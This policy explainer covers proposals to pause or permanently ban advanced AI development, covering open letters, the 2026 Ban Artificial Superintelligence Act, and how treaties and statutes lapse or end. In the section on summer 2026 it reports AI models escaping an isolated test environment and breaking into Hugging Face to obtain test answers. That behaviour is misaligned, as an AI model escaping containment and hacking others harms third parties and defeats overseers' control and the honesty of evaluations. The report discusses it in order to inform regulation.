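# A permanent ban or a time-limited pause on advanced AI development, and the international agreement each would need

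## How calls to halt AI development moved from a six-month pause to a permanent ban

Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and legislators have asked governments to stop companies from building more powerful artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about how long the stop should last. Some want a permanent ban, which holds until a legislature or the countries in a treaty repeal it. Others want a time-limited pause, which ends on a set date unless it is renewed, or a conditional halt, which ends when a stated condition is met, such as experts agreeing that development is safe. Here "halt" means any government measure that stops some AI development, whatever its length.

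Calls to halt AI development concern a small part of the field known as frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These models write software, answer questions on most subjects and, increasingly, act as agents that carry out long computer tasks without a person approving each step. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI all build them, and several Chinese companies compete with them. The main proposals would not restrict simpler AI such as spam filters.

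Developers train a frontier model by running vast quantities of text and other data through thousands of specialised chips, which gradually adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, written as a power of ten. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to complete 10^25 operations, while ten thousand such chips running without a break would need under twelve days. People who draft rules like to use training compute because a company can work it out before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It is only a rough measure of ability, though, since better methods produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

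Large models worry people partly because developers have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. Developers reward behaviour they like during training, rather than programming those aims directly, and hope that it carries over to situations they never tried. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that a misaligned system may show no sign of misalignment until it has more autonomy or more ability. Superintelligence, the furthest point of that progression, is AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and the bills and draft treaties that would forbid it define it differently.

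Two dangers drive the debate. One is loss of control, in which an advanced system pursues aims that nobody gave it and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of designing and training their successors, makes this danger more pressing because each generation might build the next faster than people could. In June 2026, by Nolan's account, Anthropic reported that its Claude models already wrote the large majority of the code going into its codebase. If a slightly misaligned system designs its successor, people have less time to notice the fault and understand less about what they would be correcting.

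The other danger is catastrophic misuse, in which an AI system obeys a user who wants to kill a great many people. The usual example is a pathogen. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains that an AI model could help to develop a vaccine after an attacker released a deadly germ, but the vaccine would take a long time and many people would die waiting for it. The centre, a non-profit, is most concerned here with open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. A company can block abuse of a model that it keeps on its own computers, but it has very little control over one it has given away. A halt on training could prevent the release of more capable models, but it would do nothing about copies already in circulation.

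### The letter of March 2023

The demand for a halt reached a mass audience in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and to include every key actor. If the laboratories did not act quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that the proposal was limited and would not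 stop AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market.

More than 31,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

The letter asked for a pause of "at least" six months and set no date on which training could resume, though people remember it as a request for six months. The signatories also wrote that developers should build powerful systems only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Read strictly, this means the pause should last until that condition is met, and six months is only the minimum. The signatories did not say what should happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months. The letter therefore already contained the disagreement between a halt with a date and a halt with a condition, before anyone had drafted a law.

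No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", and Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on AI ethics, and others thought the letter emphasized a science-fiction scenario over the harm that existing systems were already doing. In MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023), Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, said the letter had succeeded in making people feel safe to voice fears about AI. He was gloomier about everything else, saying that the companies were "still going full steam ahead" and that America had no meaningful regulation.

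A year after the letter, *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), another co-founder's review of the results, concluded that the companies had if anything sped up. Governments had done more. President Biden had signed an executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration on safe AI at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament had passed the EU AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, since the European law was in progress well before it, and none of these measures stopped a training run. Aguirre concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside", by lawmakers. The 2023 letter had asked the laboratories to act first, with governments only as a fallback, whereas the later demands go straight to governments.

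### From six months to no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher who had warned for years about AI that people could not control, responded to the letter in TIME the month it was published. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) argued that the letter asked for far too little and that the halt on large training runs should be indefinite and worldwide. If solving alignment might take several decades, and any sufficiently intelligent misaligned system might cause human extinction, Yudkowsky reasoned, a six-month pause would achieve almost nothing. He acknowledged that nuclear-armed countries would have to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. His conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of decades. Someone who shared his fear of extinction but expected a solution within five years could just as easily call for a long pause.

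In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute issued another appeal, this one a single sentence with a preamble. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a "prohibition" on developing superintelligence, which would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" and adds that many leading companies have said they aim to build it within a decade.

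The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern AI, as well as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute's website has since put the total at 134,015.

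The new statement called for a longer halt than the 2023 letter, but a narrower one. It had no six-month limit, and a company could go on training models far beyond GPT-4 as long as it was not developing superintelligence. The signatories want a conditional halt, because they name the circumstances in which it would end, although the statement uses the word "prohibition" and press reports mostly described it as a call for a ban. They do not specify how many scientists make a broad consensus, who would count them, or how the public would register its support. Unless someone has the authority to declare the conditions met, the prohibition could last as long as a permanent one.

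### The summer of 2026

Until July 2026, the case for a halt had rested more on argument than on events. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to store and share AI models and code. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, in an isolated environment and with the models set to refuse less than usual. Two of them, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, escaped that environment onto the internet, worked out that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to take them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

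Anthropic and Meta soon reported escapes of their own. OpenAI and outside researchers later found that the Hugging Face attack was much larger than OpenAI had first reported, and that OpenAI's agents had escaped on other occasions, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026), a report by NPR.

The attack on Hugging Face is much better evidence that companies can fail to contain their current models than that a future model would escape for good. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, and the isolation that OpenAI relied on failed, which is loss of control in a plain sense. But OpenAI had deliberately switched off safeguards and set the models a hacking task, the models were after test answers rather than power, and people did stop them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew a more worried conclusion. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic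 Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he warns against dismissing the episode as a one-off and fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the entire internet.

A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one later. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals, so the option is of little use unless someone can verify that all of them are slowing down at once.

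Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wanted a pause. In a letter of 10 August to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, Sanders (2026) cited the escaped models and the news that AI had helped to create new viruses, and quoted the three companies' promises to stop if their systems became too dangerous. Eight days later OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company paused partly because the hacking ability of an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the level that its policy labels "Critical". OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

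On that same day, Sanders announced legislation for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Public attention jumped the following week, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligence, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk reports that Sanders's office cited the summer's escapes as justification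 for the bill.

The heads of the AI companies also changed their positions, but by less. On 12 September Amodei published a proposal to "pace the frontier", and Altman and Musk agreed with it within hours. In 2023 Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down, but he now called the situation "totally different" (Sharma 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). He also said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). It means giving companies time to make each model safe and letting outsiders confirm that they have.

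### Should a halt have an end built in?

A slowdown of that kind is not a halt, and whether it would be enough is a separate dispute. People who do want governments to stop some AI development disagree about whether the law or treaty should end on a set date or when a condition is met, or stay in force until it is repealed. Much of the practical difference is in who needs a majority, because supporters of a pause must win a vote to extend it when it is about to expire, while under a permanent ban the people who want to resume development must win a vote to repeal it. The two can also be combined, as in Sanders's plan, which would ban superintelligence and pause development of the less capable systems that might lead to it.

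Many people oppose a halt of any length. Amodei warns in his essay that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposes a worldwide pause even if governments could achieve one. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose fears that the global government needed to enforce it would greatly raise the risk of permanent tyranny. These objections still matter to someone who has decided that some halt is necessary, because they are stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. A worldwide enforcement body is more alarming if it has no closing date, and the forgone benefits grow with every year the halt lasts.

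## What makes a halt permanent or temporary, in law and in treaties

The default if nobody acts is a better guide to how long a halt would last in practice than how long its supporters want it to last. If a country passes a halt and its politicians then do nothing more about it for ten years, a five-year pause will have lapsed halfway through, and companies will be free to resume the training it prohibited. A permanent ban will still be in force, and so will a conditional halt unless whoever has the authority to judge the condition has ruled that development is safe.

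A conditional halt therefore depends heavily on who judges whether its conditions are met, and small drafting choices can make it work like a ban or a pause. If a panel of scientists must certify that development is safe and Congress must then vote to accept the certificate, the halt continues whenever Congress does nothing, as a permanent ban would. If development instead becomes legal unless a regulator objects within ninety days, the halt ends when the regulator lets the deadline pass.

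### What repeal takes

No ordinary statute is permanent in the strict sense, because a legislature cannot bind its successors. Even if Congress wrote into a ban that no later Congress may lift it, a later Congress could still repeal the whole law, including that clause. In the United States, a repeal must pass like any other law, with a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate and the president's signature, or with two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Senators can also hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate, so 41 senators can usually block a repeal.

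Forty-one senators can block the extension of a pause as easily as the repeal of a ban. Suppose 55 senators want the halt to continue and 45 want it to end. If the law is a permanent ban, the halt continues, because its opponents are 15 votes short of the 60 they need to repeal it. If the law is a pause about to expire, the halt ends, because its supporters are five votes short of the 60 they need to extend it. The results would be the same if 45 wanted the halt to continue and 55 wanted it to end. With anywhere from 41 to 59 supporters, the outcome depends on whether the law expires by default, not on which side has the majority. In practice the threshold is less rigid, since a majority of senators can change their own rules, and Congress often attaches an extension to a larger bill that few members dare to vote down. Still, an expiry date can end a ban that most senators want to keep. In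 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic rifles for ten years. In March 2004, 52 senators voted to renew the ban, but the bill that carried the renewal failed, and the ban lapsed that September.

A constitutional amendment would be harder to undo, because repealing one takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Even so, the amendment that prohibited alcohol took effect in 1920 and was repealed in 1933.

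### Two test cases

An American halt starting in a given year could be, for example, a five-year pause, a permanent ban, or a conditional halt that ends when a federal agency, advised by scientists, finds that companies can develop advanced AI safely.

If researchers solve alignment in year four, the five-year pause ends a year later, and only that year of benefits is lost. This good result is partly luck, because a solution in year seven would have come two years after the pause lapsed. The permanent ban stays until Congress repeals it, and many members might not want to, because alignment does not prevent deliberate misuse and some voters would support the ban to protect their jobs whatever researchers had proved. The conditional halt gives the best result here, provided that the agency can recognise a solution. Some critics argue that nobody can show a system to be safe without first building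 it, in which case the agency would never have anything to certify.

Suppose that nobody has solved alignment, and in year three voters elect a president who wants development to resume but has only 52 friendly senators. The permanent ban holds up best. The president cannot get a repeal through the Senate and can only decline to enforce the law, as President Trump did in January 2025 when he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. He then extended that order several times. But a company that spent billions of dollars on an illegal training run would risk prosecution by a later government. The pause lasts two more years, and the president can then let it expire by vetoing any extension.

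The conditional halt could end within months. A president could appoint a new head of the agency, who would then find that development is safe. Opponents could sue, and a court might strike down a finding with no evidence behind it, but Congress would not have to vote. An official can end this halt without a new law, which made it work best when researchers solved alignment but also makes it the easiest halt to subvert. Giving the decision to a panel whose members serve long fixed terms would help against a hostile president, but the panel would be harder to replace if it were too cautious.

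### Leaving a treaty

How firmly a treaty binds a future government depends partly on the rules for leaving it. The general rules are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. China has joined the convention. The United States signed but never ratified it, though American officials treat much of it as customary law, which binds countries even if they haven't joined.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can end, or a party can leave it, as its text provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the text doesn't mention ending or leaving, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A country with that right must give at least twelve months' notice. On paper, then, the most permanent halt is a treaty with no exit clause. A legislature can repeal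 a statute, but a single government could keep such a treaty in force by refusing consent. If researchers solved alignment in year four, a country with no frontier AI companies would lose little by keeping the American and Chinese ones idle, and might refuse to consent unless it was paid.

Few people have studied how a treaty on AI would end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a workshop paper by a researcher at ETH Zurich, examines the question in detail. It gives the UN Charter as an example of a treaty with no exit terms. Finke thinks a party to such a treaty on AI might still be able to withdraw under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which applies after a fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform their remaining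 obligations. Finke thinks the most likely trigger is a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the treaty's members have.

This probably would not work, because Article 62 also requires that the parties did not foresee the change. Everyone who negotiates an AI treaty will foresee that an outsider might catch up, and Finke's recommendations are built around that possibility. The negotiators will also foresee a solution to alignment, since that is what the parties would be waiting for. A change of government would not count either, because treaties bind states regardless of who governs them. Article 65 also requires a country that wants to leave to notify the others, give its reasons and normally wait three months. If any of them objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Cheating by another party is a more promising ground. Under Article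 60, if one party's serious breach radically changes the position of all the others, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself, and a secret training run by a major power might well qualify.

Most arms control treaties have a clause that lets a party withdraw. The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests was of unlimited duration, but any party could leave on three months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests, according to the text in Hansard (1963), the record of the British Parliament. The drafters of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, copied this clause but made leaving slightly harder. According to Nielsen and Simpson (2004), they added that a departing country must also notify the UN Security Council and state what the extraordinary events were.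 A treaty with this clause is a conditional halt, because each country still decides for itself whether its interests are in jeopardy.

A treaty of unlimited duration can still allow a party to leave, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty did. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to restrict defences against long-range missiles. By 2001 the United States wanted to build such defences, and it could seek to leave through the treaty's withdrawal clause or under the general doctrine of changed circumstances. *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, a note from the American Society of International Law, records that John Bolton, then an undersecretary of state, indicated that the government might choose the clause. It gave notice under the clause that December, and the withdrawal took effect six months later. The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's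 *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cites the end of the Soviet Union and the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction to other states and groups. It contains no claim that Russia had broken the treaty.

A treaty is also easier than a statute for an American president to abandon. In January 2026 President Trump directed the government to leave the UN's framework convention on climate change, which the Senate had approved in 1992 without opposition. According to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, the mainstream legal view is that a president acting alone may withdraw the country from a Senate-approved treaty if international law permits the exit and neither the Senate nor Congress has limited it. The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 1979. Congress could pass a law against withdrawal, as it did for NATO in 2023, but Lawfare,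 a site on national security law, doubts that judges would rule on a dispute over such a law.

So the hostile president in the second test case could probably withdraw the United States from an AI treaty within months, while the American statute stayed in force because fewer than 60 senators supported repeal. American companies would then be under a ban that no longer bound anyone abroad, and the senators blocking repeal would face heavy pressure to give way.

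### How earlier treaties ended

Finke reviewed the exit terms of the main treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out criteria for ending the whole treaty. The exit terms mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. A treaty that ended when scientists judged development safe would therefore differ from all of them.

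The treaties that come closest to a time-limited pause are the two that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty I (START I)*, signed in 1991, was to run for 15 years and could be extended by five years at a time only if both sides agreed. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 ran alongside START, and its text, printed by Outlook India, confirms that START "remains in force". Finke instead describes the Moscow Treaty as following START after the Soviet collapse, before New START superseded it. START expired on schedule in December 2009, before its replacement was ready, and the two countries went fourteen months without its inspections.

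That replacement, New START, took effect in February 2011 for ten years, with the option of five more. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, President Biden agreed to the extension two weeks after taking office, only days before the treaty would have expired. (Finke puts the agreement a month before the expiry date.) Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits informally for another year, and Trump called it a good idea, but the American government never formally replied. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their long-range nuclear weapons. It expired even though both presidents had said they were open to keeping the limits.

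A date in a treaty does not always work this way, however. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Under Article XXIII, in the text at ibiblio, an online library, it would stay in force until 31 December 1936 and continue after that by default. Any one party could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan did so at the first opportunity. *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, a statement by the American secretary of state (Hull, 1934), confirms that the notice arrived that day and that the limits would hold until the end of 1936. Finke writes that Japan gave notice "at the end of the 24-year period", which cannot be right because the treaty ended less than 15 years after its signing. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary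 of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the system of ratios, which allowed it fewer large warships than Britain or America. The treaty could have continued indefinitely, but it ended because one major power thought the terms unfair.

Its drafters also planned for new technology. They scheduled a conference after eight years to consider what changes "technical and scientific developments" might require, and they allowed any party that felt its security had changed to call a meeting. An AI treaty would need something similar, probably with much less than eight years between meetings. The naval powers also combined temporary and permanent terms in one treaty. Most of the London Naval Treaty of 1930 was due to lapse in 1936, but its part on submarine warfare was to stay in force "without limit of time" (copy at the National Library of New Zealand). Sanders's plan to ban superintelligence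 and pause other advanced AI has the same structure.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came up for extension after 25 years, but its parties did not have the option of letting it lapse. Article X, in the text published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*), called for a conference to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. (The same article sets three months' notice for withdrawal, not the six that Finke gives.) By the time the conference met in 1995, Canada had gathered 111 sponsors for an indefinite extension among the 175 countries taking part. The chairman, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, never held a vote. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, he instead got the countries to agree that a majority favored indefinite extension, which was enough for a decision.

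Some countries resented the 1995 decision to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. In the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), Malaysia's delegate objects that there was no consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently. Malaysia and others had proposed renewing the treaty for 25 years at a time. They worried that without a renewal date, the nuclear powers would feel less pressure to keep their promise to work towards disarmament. A permanent AI treaty would raise the same worry for countries that accepted limits in return for a promise, such as a share in the benefits of safe AI.

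The Paris Agreement on climate change is the least stable of the environmental treaties. Any country may leave on one year's notice once the agreement has been in force for that country for three years. The United States left under Trump, applied to rejoin on Biden's first day in office, and left again on 27 January 2026. Rejoining takes 30 days. A country that returns after four years will have emitted more carbon than it should have, but it can resume cutting. Rejoining an AI treaty after four years would not help much if the country had already built the system the treaty existed to prevent.

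The ozone treaties have done better. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (unrelated to the convention on treaty law), governments agreed to cooperate on research but set no binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added those limits two years later. Both treaties allow withdrawal after four years, but no country has withdrawn. Finke takes this two-stage approach as the model for an AI treaty.

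### Finke's proposal for an AI treaty

The treaty Finke has in mind caps training compute. Better data and methods would still improve models under the cap. The parties would raise the cap in steps, and Finke calls anything that triggers a step a relaxation condition. The members would be the NATO countries and China. Finke assumes that countries outside the treaty, such as Russia, India, Japan and South Korea, have much less ability to build frontier AI than the members but still enough to matter. No member can switch off another's chips, so the main penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation. Finke also assumes that the United States leads China by about seven months, that the members expect large economic gains from AI, and that they fear it about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

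The argument depends heavily on the last of these assumptions. Finke notes that many leading figures in AI, American and Chinese, have signed a statement comparing the risk to nuclear war, and reasons that governments willing to negotiate would probably share their view. But the scientists and company executives who signed it do not negotiate treaties. A government might also negotiate mainly to slow a rival.

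Finke judges relaxation conditions by four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep it from being satisfied. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that the condition holds. Preservation of sovereignty is whether a government keeps a plausible way out if it changes its mind, which matters because a government with no way out is more likely to cheat. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke ranks them in that order of importance, except that sovereignty comes ahead of verifiability, and grades seven kinds of condition:

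| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (a permanent treaty) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| One joint project for all members | Medium | High | Low | Low |
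| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Finke gives a permanent treaty a medium grade for accuracy. All the parties would have to consent to end it, and if they did, the danger would probably have fallen, but the treaty might also outlast the danger. A time limit is familiar and easy to check, but companies that expect it to expire can use the last years to prepare. This is a form of the overhang problem, in which chips and methods accumulate during a halt and allow a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Some of the other grades look too generous. Finke gives the absence of incidents a high grade for verifiability, while conceding that it can be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused a given harm. Its medium grade for accuracy is also hard to reconcile with Finke's own objections that someone could stage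 incidents to prolong the halt, and that a few quiet years with restricted models would be weak evidence about unrestricted ones.

A joint project would replace the race between companies with a single global programme, so that its members could decide together how much to spend on safety. Finke doubts that many governments would want to create a body that powerful. If the treaty required a particular country to join before the limits could loosen, that country could keep the limits in place for everyone else by staying out.

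Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that makes advanced AI less dangerous, including alignment research, better defences against cyberattacks and plans for mass unemployment. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, and the one that supporters of a conditional halt usually have in mind. A council of experts could judge it by estimating how likely AI is to cause human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the treaty. Governments might not accept the estimate, since they could weigh unemployment against extinction differently or be more or less cautious than the council. The council could instead work from a list of specific technical achievements. Finke suggests mathematical proofs that a system will not produce harmful output, or a full account of the concepts a model uses to reach its answers.

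A third possibility is a test of whether people can trick a model into helping them do harm. Finke describes how hard it is to set a passing mark for such a test. In one experiment, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a protected model, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the cap too early.

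Finke does not choose among these tests. The recommended treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would develop conditions for relaxing the halt and propose them to the parties. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

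Finke bases the four months on how quickly a data centre can be built. He imagines an outsider that has bought enough chips to train a model at the cap and has begun to build a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a member that gave notice on the day construction began could resume training before the outsider caught up. Four months would be at the 28th percentile of notice periods in Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau's 2010 study of 86 international agreements, shorter than most. But a notice period also protects the countries that stay. If the United States or China gave notice for a bad reason, the others would have four months to persuade it to stay or to prepare. The departing country would need no new data centres, because the treaty would let its existing ones keep running models for customers, and it could switch those chips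 to training. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty. That is an odd example, since any single party could end the Washington treaty for everyone, as Japan did.

A more basic problem is that conditions left until later cannot yet be graded for accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks highest. Until the parties agree on conditions, the treaty is a five-year pause, and a time limit has a low grade for accuracy. If they agree on neither conditions nor an extension, the cap disappears after five years. A government that wants to race ahead can therefore reject whatever the organisation suggests, refuse the extension, and wait, without having to propose lax conditions or argue that AI is safe. Finke requires the parties' agreement so that the conditions are neither too lax nor too strict,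 but letting the cap lapse by default favours whichever government is least worried. Finke also mentions a variation in which the agreement of a chosen group of members would be enough. This would stop small holdouts from blocking agreement, but probably not the United States or China, which would surely be in the group.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its parties to decide after 25 years how long to extend it, and did not give them the option of letting it expire. An AI treaty could do the same: if the parties had not agreed on conditions after five years, the cap would stay, and a majority would decide only how long to keep it. Fewer governments would sign such a treaty, because they could not count on it ending. A withdrawal clause might make them more willing, but a major power that used it would probably cause the treaty to collapse.

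## What a ban would forbid: superintelligence, advanced models or research

The scope of a halt matters at least as much as its length. A permanent ban on something nobody can build yet might not affect companies for years, while a one-year pause on all large training runs would immediately affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Someone who calls for a ban on AI could want governments to end all AI research, cap the size of training runs, outlaw systems with particular dangerous abilities, or outlaw particular kinds of research, especially using AI to build better AI.

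Hardly anyone proposes to end all AI research. The 2023 open letter did not call for a halt to ordinary research. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that when Representative Greg Casar presented the bill he wrote with Bernie Sanders, he told reporters it would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs".

The narrower targets differ mainly in when anyone can tell that a company has crossed the line. Under a compute threshold, a regulator can refuse permission before anything dangerous exists. A model's abilities show up only in tests after training, and sometimes months after release, when a user finds a new way to prompt it, so a ban on an ability tends to apply to systems that already exist. A ban on a kind of research would apply before anyone trained the next model, but an outsider cannot easily see what a company's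 staff, or their AI agents, are working on. Sanders and Casar used all of these targets in one bill.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September 2026, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. The bill as introduced defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that exceeds human cognitive performance "across most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. That wording comes from the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

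Sanders and Casar narrowed the definition of superintelligence in the three weeks after they announced the bill. Their original summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as any system that could "match or exceed" humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that equals a competent office worker at forty different tasks would arguably meet that description, and companies already sell such models. The later definition requires a system to exceed humans in most domains, which is a considerably higher bar.

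Neither version specifies which humans a system would be compared with. Today's best models would probably beat the average adult on most written tests of knowledge and reasoning, but no model beats the best specialist in every field. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement resolves this by requiring a system to outperform "all humans" on essentially all cognitive tasks, but a system could become very dangerous long before it met that definition.

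The part about destroying humanity has a different weakness, which is that nobody can safely test for it. A prosecutor would have to argue from lesser abilities. The bill also forbids systems that show lesser abilities, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, followed by a list of six. The accounts in Reason, Roll Call and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, a Hong Kong news report on the bill, together yield six abilities:

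- to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks
- to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- to deceive humans
- to evade commands to shut down
- to modify its own functions

HK01 also names recursive self-improvement, which overlaps with the first and last of these. A system with any one of these characteristics would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy. Deployment includes use inside the company that made the system. That matters because companies use their strongest models internally before they release them, and one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was an unreleased prototype.

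The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and HK01 both report that the pause would instead apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Under the EU AI Act, regulators already presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, but the Act responds by giving its developer extra duties. The American bill would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning such a system (fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a little more training), and from deploying any that they had not yet released. On its face, that would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a fault.

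The pause would end when a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has issued the required safety rules. After that, a company would need the government's authorisation to develop or distribute advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before each development project and get approval again before releasing the result. A board of experts would advise the department. Department officials could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

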